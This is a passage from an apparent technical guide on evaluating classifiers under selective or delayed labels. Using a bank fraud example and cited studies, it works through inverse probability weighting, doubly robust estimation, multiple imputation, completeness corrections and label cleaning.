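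The bank can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by checking a larger share of the payments where it expects to find missed frauds. Suppose the 1,750 unflagged payments with the highest scores contain 140 missed frauds, and the other 7,000 contain 60. If investigators check 20% of the higher-scoring group and 5% of the rest, they make 700 checks and get an estimate about as precise as one from 930 checks spread evenly. The most efficient split makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times √[p(1 − p)], where p is the fraction of the group's payments that are missed frauds.

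The bank doesn't know those shares in advance, so Tang and colleagues propose estimating them from a random pilot sample and switching to uneven checking only if the projected gain is large enough. In their simulations, this improved precision when missed cases were concentrated in certain risk groups but helped little otherwise.

### When the chance of a check varies

Payments with different chances of being checked need different weights. In the uneven design, the 350 checks of higher-scoring payments find 28 frauds and the 350 checks of the rest find 3. The correct weights are 5 for the higher-scoring payments and 20 for the others, which give 140 + 60 = 200 missed frauds and a recall of 0.80. Weighting all 700 equally, by 8,750 / 700 = 12.5, would give 388 missed frauds and a recall of 0.67.

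This is inverse probability weighting: each checked case counts as 1 divided by its chance of being checked. Let f be 1 for a flagged case, r be 1 for a checked case, y be 1 for a positive case, and e be the chance of a check given everything recorded about the case. Then

recall = Σ(f × r × y / e) / Σ(r × y / e)

where both sums run over all cases. Replacing y by 1 − y gives the false positive rate.

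The evaluator knows e when a lottery picks the cases, but has to estimate it when doctors or analysts pick them, usually with a statistical model of which cases they checked in the past. Errors in that model make the weights wrong.

A doubly robust estimate offers some protection by adding a second model, which predicts the chance q that a case is positive. Each case then contributes

q + r(y − q) / e

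in place of r × y / e. For an unchecked case this is just the prediction. For a checked case the second term corrects the prediction by the error that the check revealed, scaled up to represent similar unchecked cases. With large samples the estimate is right if either model is right, even if the other is wrong.

In the example of the bank's uneven checks, suppose the evaluator's model predicts that 6% of the higher-scoring unflagged payments and 1% of the rest are fraudulent, when the true figures are 8% and 0.86%. The predictions add up to 175 missed frauds. In the higher-scoring group, the checks found 28 frauds where the model predicted 21, which adds 5 × 7 = 35. In the other group, they found 3 where it predicted 3.5, which subtracts 20 × 0.5 = 10. The corrected total is 175 + 35 − 10 = 200, which is the true number of missed frauds.

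If the predictions were right and the weights were wrong, the corrections would average zero and the total would again be 200. But double robustness does not protect against error when both are wrong. With the wrong predictions and the single weight of 12.5, the total would be 256 and recall would be 0.76.

Both methods also require every kind of case to have some chance of being checked, because otherwise the weight would be 1 divided by zero. Labels must also be missing at random, which means that among similar cases, whether a case is checked is unrelated to its true label. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the data record everything relevant. This can happen, for example, when experts agree so completely about some kinds of case that they never check any of them.

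Experienced analysts are likely to break the condition on labels, because they choose payments partly by clues that the bank doesn't record. Suppose they picked the 875 unflagged payments themselves and again found 20 frauds. If those clues made them twice as likely to pick a fraud as a legitimate payment, the unflagged payments contain only about 101 frauds, and recall is 0.89. If the clues made them half as likely, there are about 391 frauds, and recall is 0.67. The evaluator can't estimate this ratio from the checks, but can report how recall changes over a plausible range of ratios. Arifin and Yusof describe a published method that does this separately for positive and negative test results.

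### How well the corrections work in tests

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulated 10,000 cases and a perfectly calibrated classifier, then hid some labels according to different rules.

| Which labels were more likely to be known | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases (true values) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
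| Cases that are hard to classify | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cases that are easy to classify | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Negatives, twice as likely as positives | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Positives, twice as likely as negatives | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Calibration estimates stayed correct when the chance of knowing a case's label depended on its difficulty, but went wrong when that chance depended on its true class. The opposite was true of recall and AUC. A good calibration plot from the checked cases is therefore no evidence that recall or AUC measured on those cases can be trusted.

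Inverse probability weighting restored the true values under every rule, even when the chance of a known label depended on the label itself. It worked in that case only because Corbin and colleagues had set those chances and could calculate the weights from them. An evaluator with real data wouldn't know those chances.

They then used hospital records from Stanford to study classifiers that affect which cases get labels. The three classifiers predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal, so that an alert can advise doctors not to order tests with predictable results. When doctors follow the advice, the easiest cases never get labels, which leaves the harder ones for evaluation. In simulated use, the AUC on the labeled cases was up to 20% below the true value. A hospital could wrongly conclude that the classifier was failing and switch it off.

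Their solution is to withhold a random share of the alerts. If the hospital withholds 5%, each test ordered in those cases counts 20 times, and tests that would never have triggered an alert count once. The weighted AUC matched the true AUC at every alert threshold they tried, but it became less precise as the withheld share shrank.

When a doctor orders a test despite seeing an alert, the method discards the result, because the doctor may have acted on something that isn't in the records. A bank that gets labels from more than one source must also account for how each label was obtained. Suppose customers report 40 of the 200 missed frauds. If the bank added these to the frauds found by the random checks and counted each one ten times, it would estimate 560 missed frauds and a recall of 0.59. It should instead count each reported fraud once and use the random checks only to estimate the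 number of missed frauds among the remaining payments.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses the harder problem of estimating how well a classifier will do on a hospital's patients before any of them have labels. Its doubly robust estimate uses labelled patients from another hospital, weighting each by the inverse of their chance of being tested and by how much more common such patients are in the unlabelled hospital. The estimate also requires that patients with the same features have the same risk in both hospitals.

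They tested it on patient features from a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions. They simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error, and made labels rarer for older patients. In the three hospitals whose patients differed from those of the original hospital, their estimate had the least bias. Applying both weights without a model of the outcome gave substantial bias. The reduction in total error was less consistent, because in two of the three hospitals a simpler method that corrected for only one of the two problems did about as well.

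Ulichney and Coston also tried the methods on results from real laboratory tests, which doctors order for only some patients. The methods sometimes gave quite different answers, but without the missing results nobody can say which was closest to the truth. In another simulation, an unrecorded factor influenced both who was tested and who was ill. Every method, including theirs, became more biased as that factor grew stronger.

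### A heart study in which the ranking reversed

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* how an unrecorded factor can make a classifier that works well on tested patients worse than chance on untested ones. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm the condition only by catheterization, passing a thin tube to the heart to examine its arteries.

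The researchers took three large ECG models and trained each to predict which catheterized patients would have a blocked artery reopened or bypassed within ten days. The data covered 2,157 catheterized patients from the emergency department of an American hospital. They then applied the models to 42,671 patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, and compared the scores with major cardiac events and deaths over the next 30 days.

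| Model | AUC for artery procedures, catheterized patients | AUC for major cardiac events, untested patients | AUC for death, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that patients who went on to have a cardiac event tended to have lower scores than those who did not.

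Schubert and colleagues explain the reversal by distinguishing disease that shows on an ECG from disease that doesn't. Patients with alarming ECGs usually get tested, while those with normal ECGs get tested mainly if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test. These other signs often point to disease that the ECG can't show, so the tested patients with normal ECGs are an unusually sick group. A model trained only on the ECGs and test results therefore learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of high risk.

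The settings of their simulation show how strong this effect can be. Disease that the ECG can't show is equally common whatever the ECG looks like, at about 318 patients in 1,000. Among the other patients, visible disease affects 5% of those with the most normal ECG and 35% of those with the most abnormal one. A worrying sign outside the ECG appears in 90% of patients with invisible disease and 10% of the rest. Doctors test 90% of patients who have the sign. Without it, they test 5% of those with the most normal ECG and 90% of those with the most abnormal one. For 1,000 patients at each extreme, these rates give:

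| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 352 of 1,000 ill (35%) | 557 of 1,000 ill (56%) |
| Tested | 264 of 351 ill (75%) | 501 of 900 ill (56%) |
| Untested | 88 of 649 ill (14%) | 56 of 100 ill (56%) |

Among tested patients, those with a normal ECG have a higher risk, so a model that ranks them higher is correct for this group. The same ranking is backwards for untested patients, and in the simulation a model trained on the tested patients had an AUC of 0.378 among the untested.

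Weighting the training cases based on their chance of being tested, estimated from the ECG alone, left the AUC at 0.378. All tested patients with the same ECG get the same weight, so the share who are ill among those with the most normal ECG stays at 75%. Using the true chances, which also depend on the worrying sign, raised the AUC to 0.638. Among tested patients with the most normal ECG, each patient without the sign then counts 171 times as much as one with it.

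Weighting the test cases by the ECG alone would mislead an evaluator in the same way. The model ranks the ECGs correctly for tested patients, and changing how often each ECG appears doesn't alter that. The weighted AUC would stay above 0.5 even though the true AUC for untested patients was 0.378.

Training only on disease that shows on the ECG also gave an AUC of 0.638 in the simulation, and the researchers tested this idea on real patients. They trained more models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, where every patient in the data had angiography and the records distinguish types of the disease. They then used these models to predict major cardiac events in the untested American patients. A model trained on heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery, which often show on the ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC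 of 0.310. A model trained on all types together had an AUC of 0.517, and risk was raised among patients with its lowest scores as well as those with its highest.

These results fit the explanation well but don't prove it, because the outcome being measured changed along with the patients. Nobody knows which untested patients had the disease, so the researchers used cardiac events as a proxy. A missed case may not lead to an event within 30 days, and events can have other causes. Doctors may also avoid catheterizing very frail patients, whose deaths would then count against a model trained to predict artery procedures.

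One comparison in the study uses the same outcome, major cardiac events, for catheterized and untested patients. The unstable angina model had an AUC of 0.402 among catheterized patients and 0.310 among untested ones. Much of its reversal was therefore already present among catheterized patients, although treatment after catheterization may have changed who had an event. The study doesn't report this comparison for the three models trained at the American hospital, so it is unclear how much of their fall from about 0.75 to about 0.4 came from selective testing. The simulation is stronger evidence that selection alone can reverse a ranking, and the ECG results show that something similar may happen in practice.

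### When nobody can check at random

When a random check is impossible or unethical, an evaluator may still be able to compare two classifiers. If investigators check every payment that either classifier flags, the ratio of the two recalls equals the ratio of the number of frauds each caught, because both recalls are divided by the same unknown total number of frauds. A new classifier that catches 880 frauds has 1.1 times the recall of one that catches 800, even if nobody knows how many frauds neither classifier caught.

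If the old classifier alone decided which cases got labels, a new classifier can score higher on those cases without being better. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* (2021) shows this in a simulation of fertility clinics, which learn the outcome only for the embryos they transfer. Two models each had a true AUC of 0.76. When one of them had chosen the embryos, its AUC on those embryos was 0.59, while the other model's was 0.74. The chosen embryos all had high scores from the model that selected them, so those scores did little to separate good embryos from bad. The gap was smaller when the two models' scores were more alike, and larger when selection was stricter.

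Differences between decision-makers can take the place of random checks. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this idea in a method they call contraction. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants, and one releases 900 while the other releases 800. The evaluator takes the 900 whose outcomes are known, removes the 100 that the algorithm scores as riskiest, as if they had been detained, and counts how many of the remaining 800 failed to return to court. The evaluator then compares that number with the same count for the 800 defendants the stricter judge released. This works only if the judges see similar defendants, and it can't assess a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

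In some cases, the outcome can't be checked because it never happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another fatal condition had intervened, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Three to five experts reviewed each of these patients and estimated the chance of recovery.

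Shen and colleagues score classifiers separately on the two groups, using real outcomes where they exist and agreement with the experts where they don't. Classifiers with similar AUCs on the known outcomes could give quite different probabilities for the other patients. Training their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. Agreement with experts is also a weaker standard than accuracy, because if the experts share the pessimism of the doctors who ended treatment, a classifier that makes the same mistake will score well.

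## Estimating scores while labels are pending

An evaluator who needs a result today can estimate the pending labels instead of waiting for them. Suppose a bank's classifier has flagged 100 payments. The bank has resolved 70 of them, 45 as fraud and 25 as legitimate, and the other 30 are pending. Precision depends on what the evaluator assumes about those 30:

| Assumption about the 30 pending payments | Precision |
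|---|---|
| All are legitimate | 45 / 100 = 0.45 |
| Leave them out | 45 / 70 = 0.64 |
| All are fraudulent | 75 / 100 = 0.75 |
| Their calibrated probabilities of fraud average 0.4 | 57 / 100 = 0.57 |

If the 70 known labels are right, true precision lies between 0.45 and 0.75, whatever the reason for the delay. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of flagged payments that are pending, here 30%. Leaving out the pending payments amounts to assuming that 64% of them are fraudulent, the same share as among the resolved ones.

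Bounds on recall are usually much wider, because the classifier did not flag most of the pending cases. Suppose the bank also knows of 10 frauds that the classifier missed, and 400 unflagged payments are pending. Recall could be as low as 45 / 455, or 0.10, and as high as 75 / 85, or 0.88. An evaluator can narrow the bounds by justifying a range for the fraud rate among pending cases. If past experience suggests that between 20% and 60% of pending flagged payments turn out to be fraudulent, precision lies between 0.51 and 0.63.

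### Drawing the missing labels many times

Multiple imputation replaces the bounds with a distribution of plausible values. Dervovic and Cashmore apply it to test labels in four steps:

1. Give every pending case a calibrated probability of being positive.
2. Draw a label for each pending case at random from its probability, so that a payment with a probability of 0.4 becomes a fraud in 40% of draws.
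3. Calculate the measure from the known and drawn labels together.
4. Repeat the draws many times, and report the average and the spread.

One draw might label 14 of the 30 pending payments as fraud, for a precision of 0.59, and the next might label 10 as fraud, for 0.55. If each pending payment has a 0.4 probability of being fraud, precision averages 0.57 over many draws with a standard deviation of 0.027, so about 95% of the values lie between 0.52 and 0.62. If the 400 unflagged payments each have a 0.02 probability of being fraud, they add 8 missed frauds on average. Recall is then about 57 / 75, or 0.76, with 95% of the values between 0.70 and 0.82.

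The evaluator can also skip the draws. Dervovic and Cashmore prove that the distributions of precision and recall are close to a normal curve when many labels are missing, and they give formulas for its centre and width. For precision, the standard deviation is √[Σp(1 − p)] / F, where the sum runs over the pending flagged cases and F is the number of flagged cases. For recall, their formula simplifies to

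√[(1 − R)²V₁ + R²V₀] / W

where R is the estimated recall, W is the estimated number of positives, and V₁ and V₀ are the sums of p(1 − p) over the flagged and unflagged pending cases.

This spread covers only the uncertainty about the missing labels of these payments. To estimate the classifier's precision on new payments, the evaluator must also account for sampling error. With 100 flagged payments, this widens the interval for precision from 0.52–0.62 to about 0.46–0.68.

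The method also draws each label independently. If all 30 pending payments came from one shop that is either honest or run by fraudsters, precision would be either 0.45 or 0.75, not close to 0.57.

Random errors in the probabilities have little effect on the estimate. Dervovic and Cashmore prove that the result is unchanged if each probability varies around the right value, because a coin whose chance of heads varies randomly but averages 0.4 still lands heads 40% of the time. An error that all the probabilities share doesn't cancel, and it changes the estimated precision by the average error in the probabilities times the share of flagged cases that are pending. Probabilities that are 0.1 too high would raise the bank's estimated precision by 0.03.

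### How imputation compared with leaving cases out

Dervovic and Cashmore tested the method on six public data sets, including bank marketing, credit and income data. They divided each data set into ten parts, trained a classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth. They then hid 10%, 20% or 30% of the test labels and tried to recover the score that the full set of labels would give. They repeated this 20 times per data set. The baseline was a bootstrap, which drops the unlabelled cases, resamples the labelled ones with replacement 10,000 times and recalculates the score each time.

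With 30% of the labels missing completely at random, the average errors were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap on labelled cases | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.098 |
| Imputation, calibrated probabilities | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Imputation, training-set share of positives for every case | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| Imputation, probability of one half for every case | 0.045 | 0.103 | 0.092 | 0.118 |

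Calibrated imputation gives only small gains on metrics other than AUC, and for precision the confidence intervals of the two methods overlap. Imputing with bad probabilities makes the estimates far worse than leaving cases out. Giving every pending case the same probability assumes that the classifier has no skill on those cases. If 1% of the bank's payments are fraudulent, this assumption would give an estimate of 0.3 frauds among the 30 pending flagged payments instead of 12.

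The study also found that imputation described the spread of likely values better than the bootstrap, but this comparison is partly unfair. A bootstrap interval describes how much a score would vary on new data, whereas the study measured how far the score was from its value on the same test set with every label known. When 10% of labels are missing at random, that distance is about a third (√0.1) of the variation on new data, so the bootstrap interval is about three times too wide. With 30% missing, it is about 1.8 times too wide. The bootstrap should therefore seem to improve as more labels go missing, and it did in the study, where the reported mismatch for precision fell from about 0.16 with 10% missing to 0.11 with 30%.

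Missing labels can't be the main cause of the bootstrap's AUC error of 0.098. Labels that are missing completely at random don't bias AUC, and the error was about 0.10 whether 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels were missing, while the bootstrap's other errors grew. The true AUC also almost always lay at the same end of the bootstrap's distribution, which suggests a constant offset. Dervovic and Cashmore give no reason for it. The bootstrap may have calculated AUC from the yes-or-no predictions instead of the scores. For the bank's classifier, with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, that mistake would turn an AUC of 0.93 into 0.875. Whatever the cause, the AUC column isn't evidence that imputation is ten times as accurate.

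Dervovic and Cashmore then made labels missing not at random, by fixing the share of positives among the hidden cases at values from 10% to 90%. Both methods did worse. Imputation still beat the bootstrap on most measures, though by less, but the bootstrap did better on recall.

This result is expected, because the design hid cases according to their class, not their score. The labelled positives were therefore still typical of all positives, and recall on them was correct apart from chance. Imputation added an error because it applied the usual probabilities to an unusual group. Suppose the classifier flagged 80 of 100 labelled positives, and 315 hidden cases are all negative. If the classifier flagged 15 of the hidden cases, with an average probability of 0.6, and gave the other 300 an average of 0.03, imputation would wrongly add nine flagged positives and nine missed ones. Estimated recall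 would fall from 0.80 to 89 / 118, or 0.75. The bootstrap would lose this advantage if lateness also depended on the score.

### Counting pending cases in a running score

Prati and de Faria use probabilities to score a classifier continuously on a data stream. When the classifier flags a payment with a calibrated probability of 0.4, their method adds 0.4 to the true positives and 0.6 to the false positives. If the payment later proves fraudulent, the method removes those amounts and adds one true positive. It must store the original 0.4, because subtracting a value recalculated with a newer calibration would leave an error in the counts. The interim estimate of precision equals the average that multiple imputation would give, but the method doesn't provide the spread across imputations.

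The method is unbiased if the probabilities are calibrated and, among cases with the same score and prediction, whether a label has arrived has nothing to do with what it is. Prati and de Faria tested it on two real streams, one of card payments and one of network connections, some of which were attacks. They simulated selective checking, in which every unflagged case got a label but only a random 10% of flagged cases did. They ran each test 15 times and compared the results with the scores on complete labels:

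| Stream | Measure | Error using labelled cases only | Error using interim estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, no delay | Recall | −0.43 | −0.01 |
| Card payments, average delay of 300 payments | Recall | −0.42 | −0.14 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Recall | −0.24 | −0.004 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Precision | −0.001 | −0.089 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Specificity | +0.036 | −0.074 |
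| Network attacks, no delay | F1 | −0.133 | −0.049 |

The method recovered recall on the network stream and on card payments without delay. Prati and de Faria call the correction "only partial" for precision, specificity and F1, which overstates its success. On the network stream, it moved the precision and specificity estimates further from their true values. Precision needed no correction, since the checked flagged cases were a random sample of all flagged cases. On card payments with delay, the interim estimates put F1 about two thirds below its true value, which was only 0.014.

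The precision error on the network stream arises because the probabilities for the unchecked flagged cases were too low. In one run that Prati and de Faria examined, these cases had an average probability of 0.862, but 96.0% of them were attacks. They made up 90% of the flagged cases, so the gap of 0.098 produces a precision error of 0.088, almost exactly the one in the table.

Weighting each checked case by the inverse of its known chance of being checked, as in the previous section, gave almost unbiased estimates of all four measures in the same runs. A bank that already uses a lottery to choose which flagged payments to check should probably use those weights. The estimates become unreliable when the score covers only recent cases, because a few checked frauds then account for most of the total weight.

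### When a classifier grades itself

Multiple imputation and interim estimates share a weakness because both use probabilities that come from labelled cases, and often from the classifier under test. When the probabilities come from the classifier, overconfidence raises its estimated score.

In an extreme example, Prati and de Faria first used the classifier's raw scores on the card payments as probabilities and estimated an F1 of 0.947, when the true value was 0.012. The classifier had learned from data in which frauds were artificially common, so its scores were far too high. Every unchecked payment was also one it had flagged, so the payment's score always supported the decision to flag it. Recalibrating the scores on the available labels brought the estimate down to 0.011.

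Milder overconfidence has a similar effect. On a stream of flights, the classifier's average confidence was 0.73 and its accuracy was 0.64. Using its raw scores for flights still in the air raised estimated accuracy by 0.09, almost exactly the gap between confidence and accuracy. After recalibration, the interim estimate differed from the estimate on landed flights by less than 0.02.

Recalibration helps only if the labelled cases resemble the pending ones. When labels arrive faster for one class than for the other, the imbalance in the arrived labels biases the calibration. In Prati and de Faria's repeated simulation with slow positives and fast negatives, recall was nearly unbiased when computed on the arrived labels but too high by 0.055 when computed with the interim estimates.

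An evaluator who knows the typical delays can adjust for this. Let p be a calibrated probability of fraud at the time of payment. Let c be the share of frauds that the bank has usually recorded by the payment's current age, and d the share of legitimate payments that it has usually confirmed. If delays depend only on the true class, the probability that a payment still pending is fraudulent is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

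Suppose p is 0.6, the bank has usually recorded 70% of frauds by this age, and it confirms no payment as legitimate until the window closes. The probability that a payment still without a label is fraudulent is then 0.18 / 0.58, or 0.31. Keeping the original 0.6 would count many frauds twice, because most frauds of this age are already on record.

The adjustment still relies on p. Suppose fraudsters change their methods, and only 40% of payments with a score of 0.6 are now fraudulent. The bank would have recorded 28% of these payments as fraud so far. Giving each of the other 72% a probability of 0.31 would bring the estimated fraud rate to 50%. Dividing 28% by the completeness of 0.7 instead gives the correct 40%, as long as people still report fraud at the same speed.

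To compare two classifiers, the evaluator should use the same probabilities and the same random draws for both. If each classifier supplies its own probabilities, the more overconfident one has an advantage. The evaluator can check the whole procedure with a two-snapshot test, which estimates the scores from a year-old snapshot and compares the estimates with the labels that have since arrived.

### Estimating performance with no labels at all

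Some monitoring tools apply the same idea to every recent case, treating them all as pending. Confidence-based performance estimation, which the open-source tool NannyML offers, calculates the expected confusion matrix from calibrated probabilities alone. Estimated precision is the average probability among flagged cases. Estimated recall is the sum of the probabilities of flagged cases divided by the sum for all cases.

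This estimate can track some changes correctly. If the bank starts to receive more borderline payments, the average probability among flagged payments falls, and so does estimated precision. But if fraudsters change their behaviour while their payments look the same, the probabilities don't change, so the estimate could stay at 0.64 even if true precision dropped to 0.40.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, an April 2026 paper, calls this a "fundamental circularity" because the method is least reliable when monitoring matters most. Drawing on earlier research, it reports that these estimates usually become too high after such a change. It also cites a 2022 result by Garg and colleagues that nobody can estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data have changed. The relation between features and labels could have changed in any way without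 affecting the features.

The paper's experiment tests alarms for changes in the data, not estimates of precision or recall. It uses about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud data set, adds artificial changes and hides the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indirect signals detected every change that altered the features, whether or not the relation between features and fraud changed too. It missed the changes that altered only that relation, which is the kind a fraudster causes by imitating ordinary customers. Some changes in the features are also harmless, so an alarm doesn't show that the classifier has got worse.

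The paper combines the completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness of the evidence into a score from 0 to 1, and treats anything below 0.5 as insufficient. After 60 days without labels, the score was 0.242 when the relation between features and fraud had changed and 0.418 when nothing had changed. Both scores are below 0.5, so falling below the threshold doesn't show whether the classifier is failing or the labels have just been missing for a long time. The further drop to 0.242 would probably be visible only in hindsight because, according to the paper, nobody can observe the loss of reliability without labels.

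### Correcting a score with a known completeness

An evaluator who has a completeness curve can correct the scores without a probability for every case. The method counts unreported cases as negative and then reverses the resulting error. If lateness has nothing to do with the score,

precision = measured precision / c

AUC = (measured AUC − b/2) / (1 − b)

where b is again the share of true positives among the assumed negatives. To find b, the evaluator divides the number of recorded positives by c, subtracts the recorded positives to get the number still hidden, and divides that by the number of assumed negatives.

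The earlier bank recorded 600 frauds among 10,000 payments, with a measured precision of 0.384 and AUC of 0.912. Adjusting these scores with the correct completeness of 0.6 gives the true precision of 0.64 and the true AUC of 0.93, while recall needs no correction.

A wrong value of c affects the measures very unequally:

| Completeness that the bank assumes | Hidden frauds | Corrected precision | Corrected false positive rate | Corrected AUC |
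|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 600 | 0.768 | 0.033 | 0.940 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 400 | 0.640 | 0.050 | 0.930 |
| 0.7 | 257 | 0.549 | 0.062 | 0.923 |

Estimated precision is inversely proportional to c, so a c that is 10% too low makes precision 11% too high. AUC barely changes because hidden frauds are a small part of the assumed negatives. It would be more sensitive to errors in c if fraud were common.

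Sampling error in c also adds error to corrected precision. The squared relative standard error of corrected precision is roughly the sum of the squared relative standard errors of measured precision and c. If the bank estimated c from 600 old frauds, corrected precision has a standard error of about 0.03. With only 30 old frauds, the standard error is about 0.10, and the correction is nearly useless. The same error in c also matters more for newer payments, because fewer of their frauds are on record. An error of 0.02 in c is a relative error of 2% when 90% of frauds are on record, but 20% when only 10% are.

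Payments of different ages need different values of c. In the earlier example with 3,000 old payments and 7,000 newer ones, overall completeness was 0.6, but it was 1 for the old payments and 0.43 for the newer ones. Dividing each group's measured precision by its own completeness gives 0.64 for both groups. Dividing by 0.6 would give 0.46 for the newer payments and 1.07 for the old ones, which is impossible because precision cannot exceed 1.

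If label lateness depends on the score, the simple AUC formula does not apply. To correct precision and recall, the evaluator then needs the completeness for flagged frauds as well as for all frauds.

### Ranking classifiers without knowing c

Choosing between classifiers requires less information than measuring the performance of either one. As noted earlier, a constant c leaves the order of classifiers by AUC unchanged, so the evaluator can choose by measured AUC without knowing c or the prevalence. Wang and colleagues prove this for expected values, so chance can still reverse the order when there are few recorded positives.

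Accuracy is harder to rank because it requires the prevalence, π. Wang and colleagues use a criterion that is equivalent to

accuracy = 2π × recall + share of cases not flagged − π

For the bank this is 0.16 + 0.875 − 0.10, or 0.935, which is correct. Suppose a second classifier has a recall of 0.90 and flags 1,450 payments instead of 1,250. If π is 0.10, it catches 100 more frauds but also raises 100 more false alarms, so the two classifiers are equally accurate. If the bank wrongly believes that π is 0.08, it will prefer the first classifier, and if it wrongly believes that π is 0.12, it will prefer the second.

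Both results assume that every positive has the same chance of being recorded. Suppose customers notice half of all frauds quickly and the other half slowly, and the bank has recorded only those noticed quickly. Classifier A has an AUC of 0.95 for frauds noticed quickly and 0.75 for those noticed slowly, so its true AUC is 0.85. Classifier B has an AUC of 0.88 for both kinds. With 1,000 frauds in 10,000 payments, the measured AUCs would be about 0.94 for A and 0.86 for B, so the bank would choose A even though B is better.

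## Cleaning negatives that may be wrong

If a bank knows its completeness, it can calculate how many frauds are hidden among its assumed negatives, but not which payments they are. Cleaning tries to identify those payments. A model or an expert picks out the assumed negatives that are probably undiscovered positives, and the developer removes them from the training data, relabels them as positive or has them rechecked. Unlike dropping all recent negatives, cleaning selects cases by their features rather than their age.

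Cleaning makes most sense when the outcome has already happened. An investigator could confirm an unreported fraud today. But if a borrower is going to default in two years, an expert has no default to find yet, and relabelling the loan only replaces its label with a prediction.

### Three ways to find doubtful negatives

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019), flags negatives that a model scores as positive. For the bank it works like this:

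1. Divide the training payments into several parts. Score each part with a model trained on the others, so that no payment gets its score from a model that has already learned its label.
2. Average the predicted probability of fraud over the recorded frauds, and use that average as the threshold.
3. Flag every assumed negative whose probability reaches the threshold. (There is a similar threshold for the negative class, and a case that reaches both goes to the class with the higher probability.)
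4. Remove the flagged payments and train again, giving the remaining cases in each class extra weight to make up for those removed.

The threshold in step 2 adjusts for the low probabilities that a model learns from late labels. If 40% of frauds have been recorded, the model gives obvious frauds a probability of about 0.4. If all the recorded frauds are obvious, the threshold is also about 0.4, so it catches the unrecorded frauds.

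Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can identify exactly which labels are wrong, but the proof assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Late labels meet this condition if c is constant, even though their errors run in only one direction. The proof also assumes that the predicted probabilities separate the true classes almost perfectly, which is much harder to achieve with fraud.

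A second approach is to find negatives that the developer can trust. Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, describe a simple version for program files. They average the features of the files with known vulnerabilities, and separately those of all the other files. A file without a known vulnerability counts as a reliable negative if it is closer to the second average than to the first. The developer can train on the known positives and reliable negatives alone, or use them to train a first classifier that labels the remaining files. The method assumes that similar files have similar labels, and that undiscovered vulnerabilities resemble the known ones. The second assumption fails if positives that take long to find have different features from those found early.

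In the third approach, experts check the assumed negatives until the budget runs out, starting with the most suspect, which are those with the highest scores. This avoids throwing away good labels if the experts can determine the correct ones, but experts often disagree. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image data, three experts judged which of 400 labels were wrong. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for reliable labels.

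### What happens to the hard cases

Suppose the bank trains on 10,000 payments, of which 1,000 are frauds, and has recorded 600 of those frauds. The features distinguish three kinds of payment, so the best a model can do is learn the share of recorded frauds in each kind.

| Kind of payment | Payments | Frauds | Frauds on record | True share | Learned share | Learned share after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
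| Suspicious | 300 | 270 | 162 | 90% | 54% | 100% |
| Mixed | 800 | 320 | 192 | 40% | 24% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 8,900 | 410 | 246 | 4.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The average probability over the 600 recorded frauds is 0.234, so confident learning flags every assumed negative among the suspicious and mixed payments. It flags 746 payments, of which 236 are unreported frauds and 510 are legitimate. The other 164 unreported frauds look ordinary and stay in the data as negatives.

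After the bank removes the flagged payments, only frauds remain among the suspicious and mixed payments, so the new classifier gives both kinds a 100% probability of fraud. Relabelling the 746 payments as frauds would have had the same effect. At a threshold of 0.5, recall on similar new payments rises from 0.27 to 0.59, while precision falls from 0.90 to 0.54.

The bank could have made that trade without cleaning, by lowering the threshold to 0.2. The main harm from cleaning is that the classifier no longer ranks suspicious payments above mixed ones. If investigators have time to check only 300 payments, they get 270 frauds with the original classifier and about 161 with the cleaned one. AUC falls only from 0.773 to 0.767. A real model would probably lose only some of this ordering, because it would blur the boundaries between the three kinds of payment.

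When c is constant, the bank can keep every assumed negative and divide the learned shares by 0.6, which gives the true 90%, 40% and 4.6%. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) builds the same idea into training. It also keeps every assumed negative, but a negative record counts less as evidence against fraud when audits miss a larger share of frauds.

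### Cleaning late labels in Firefox

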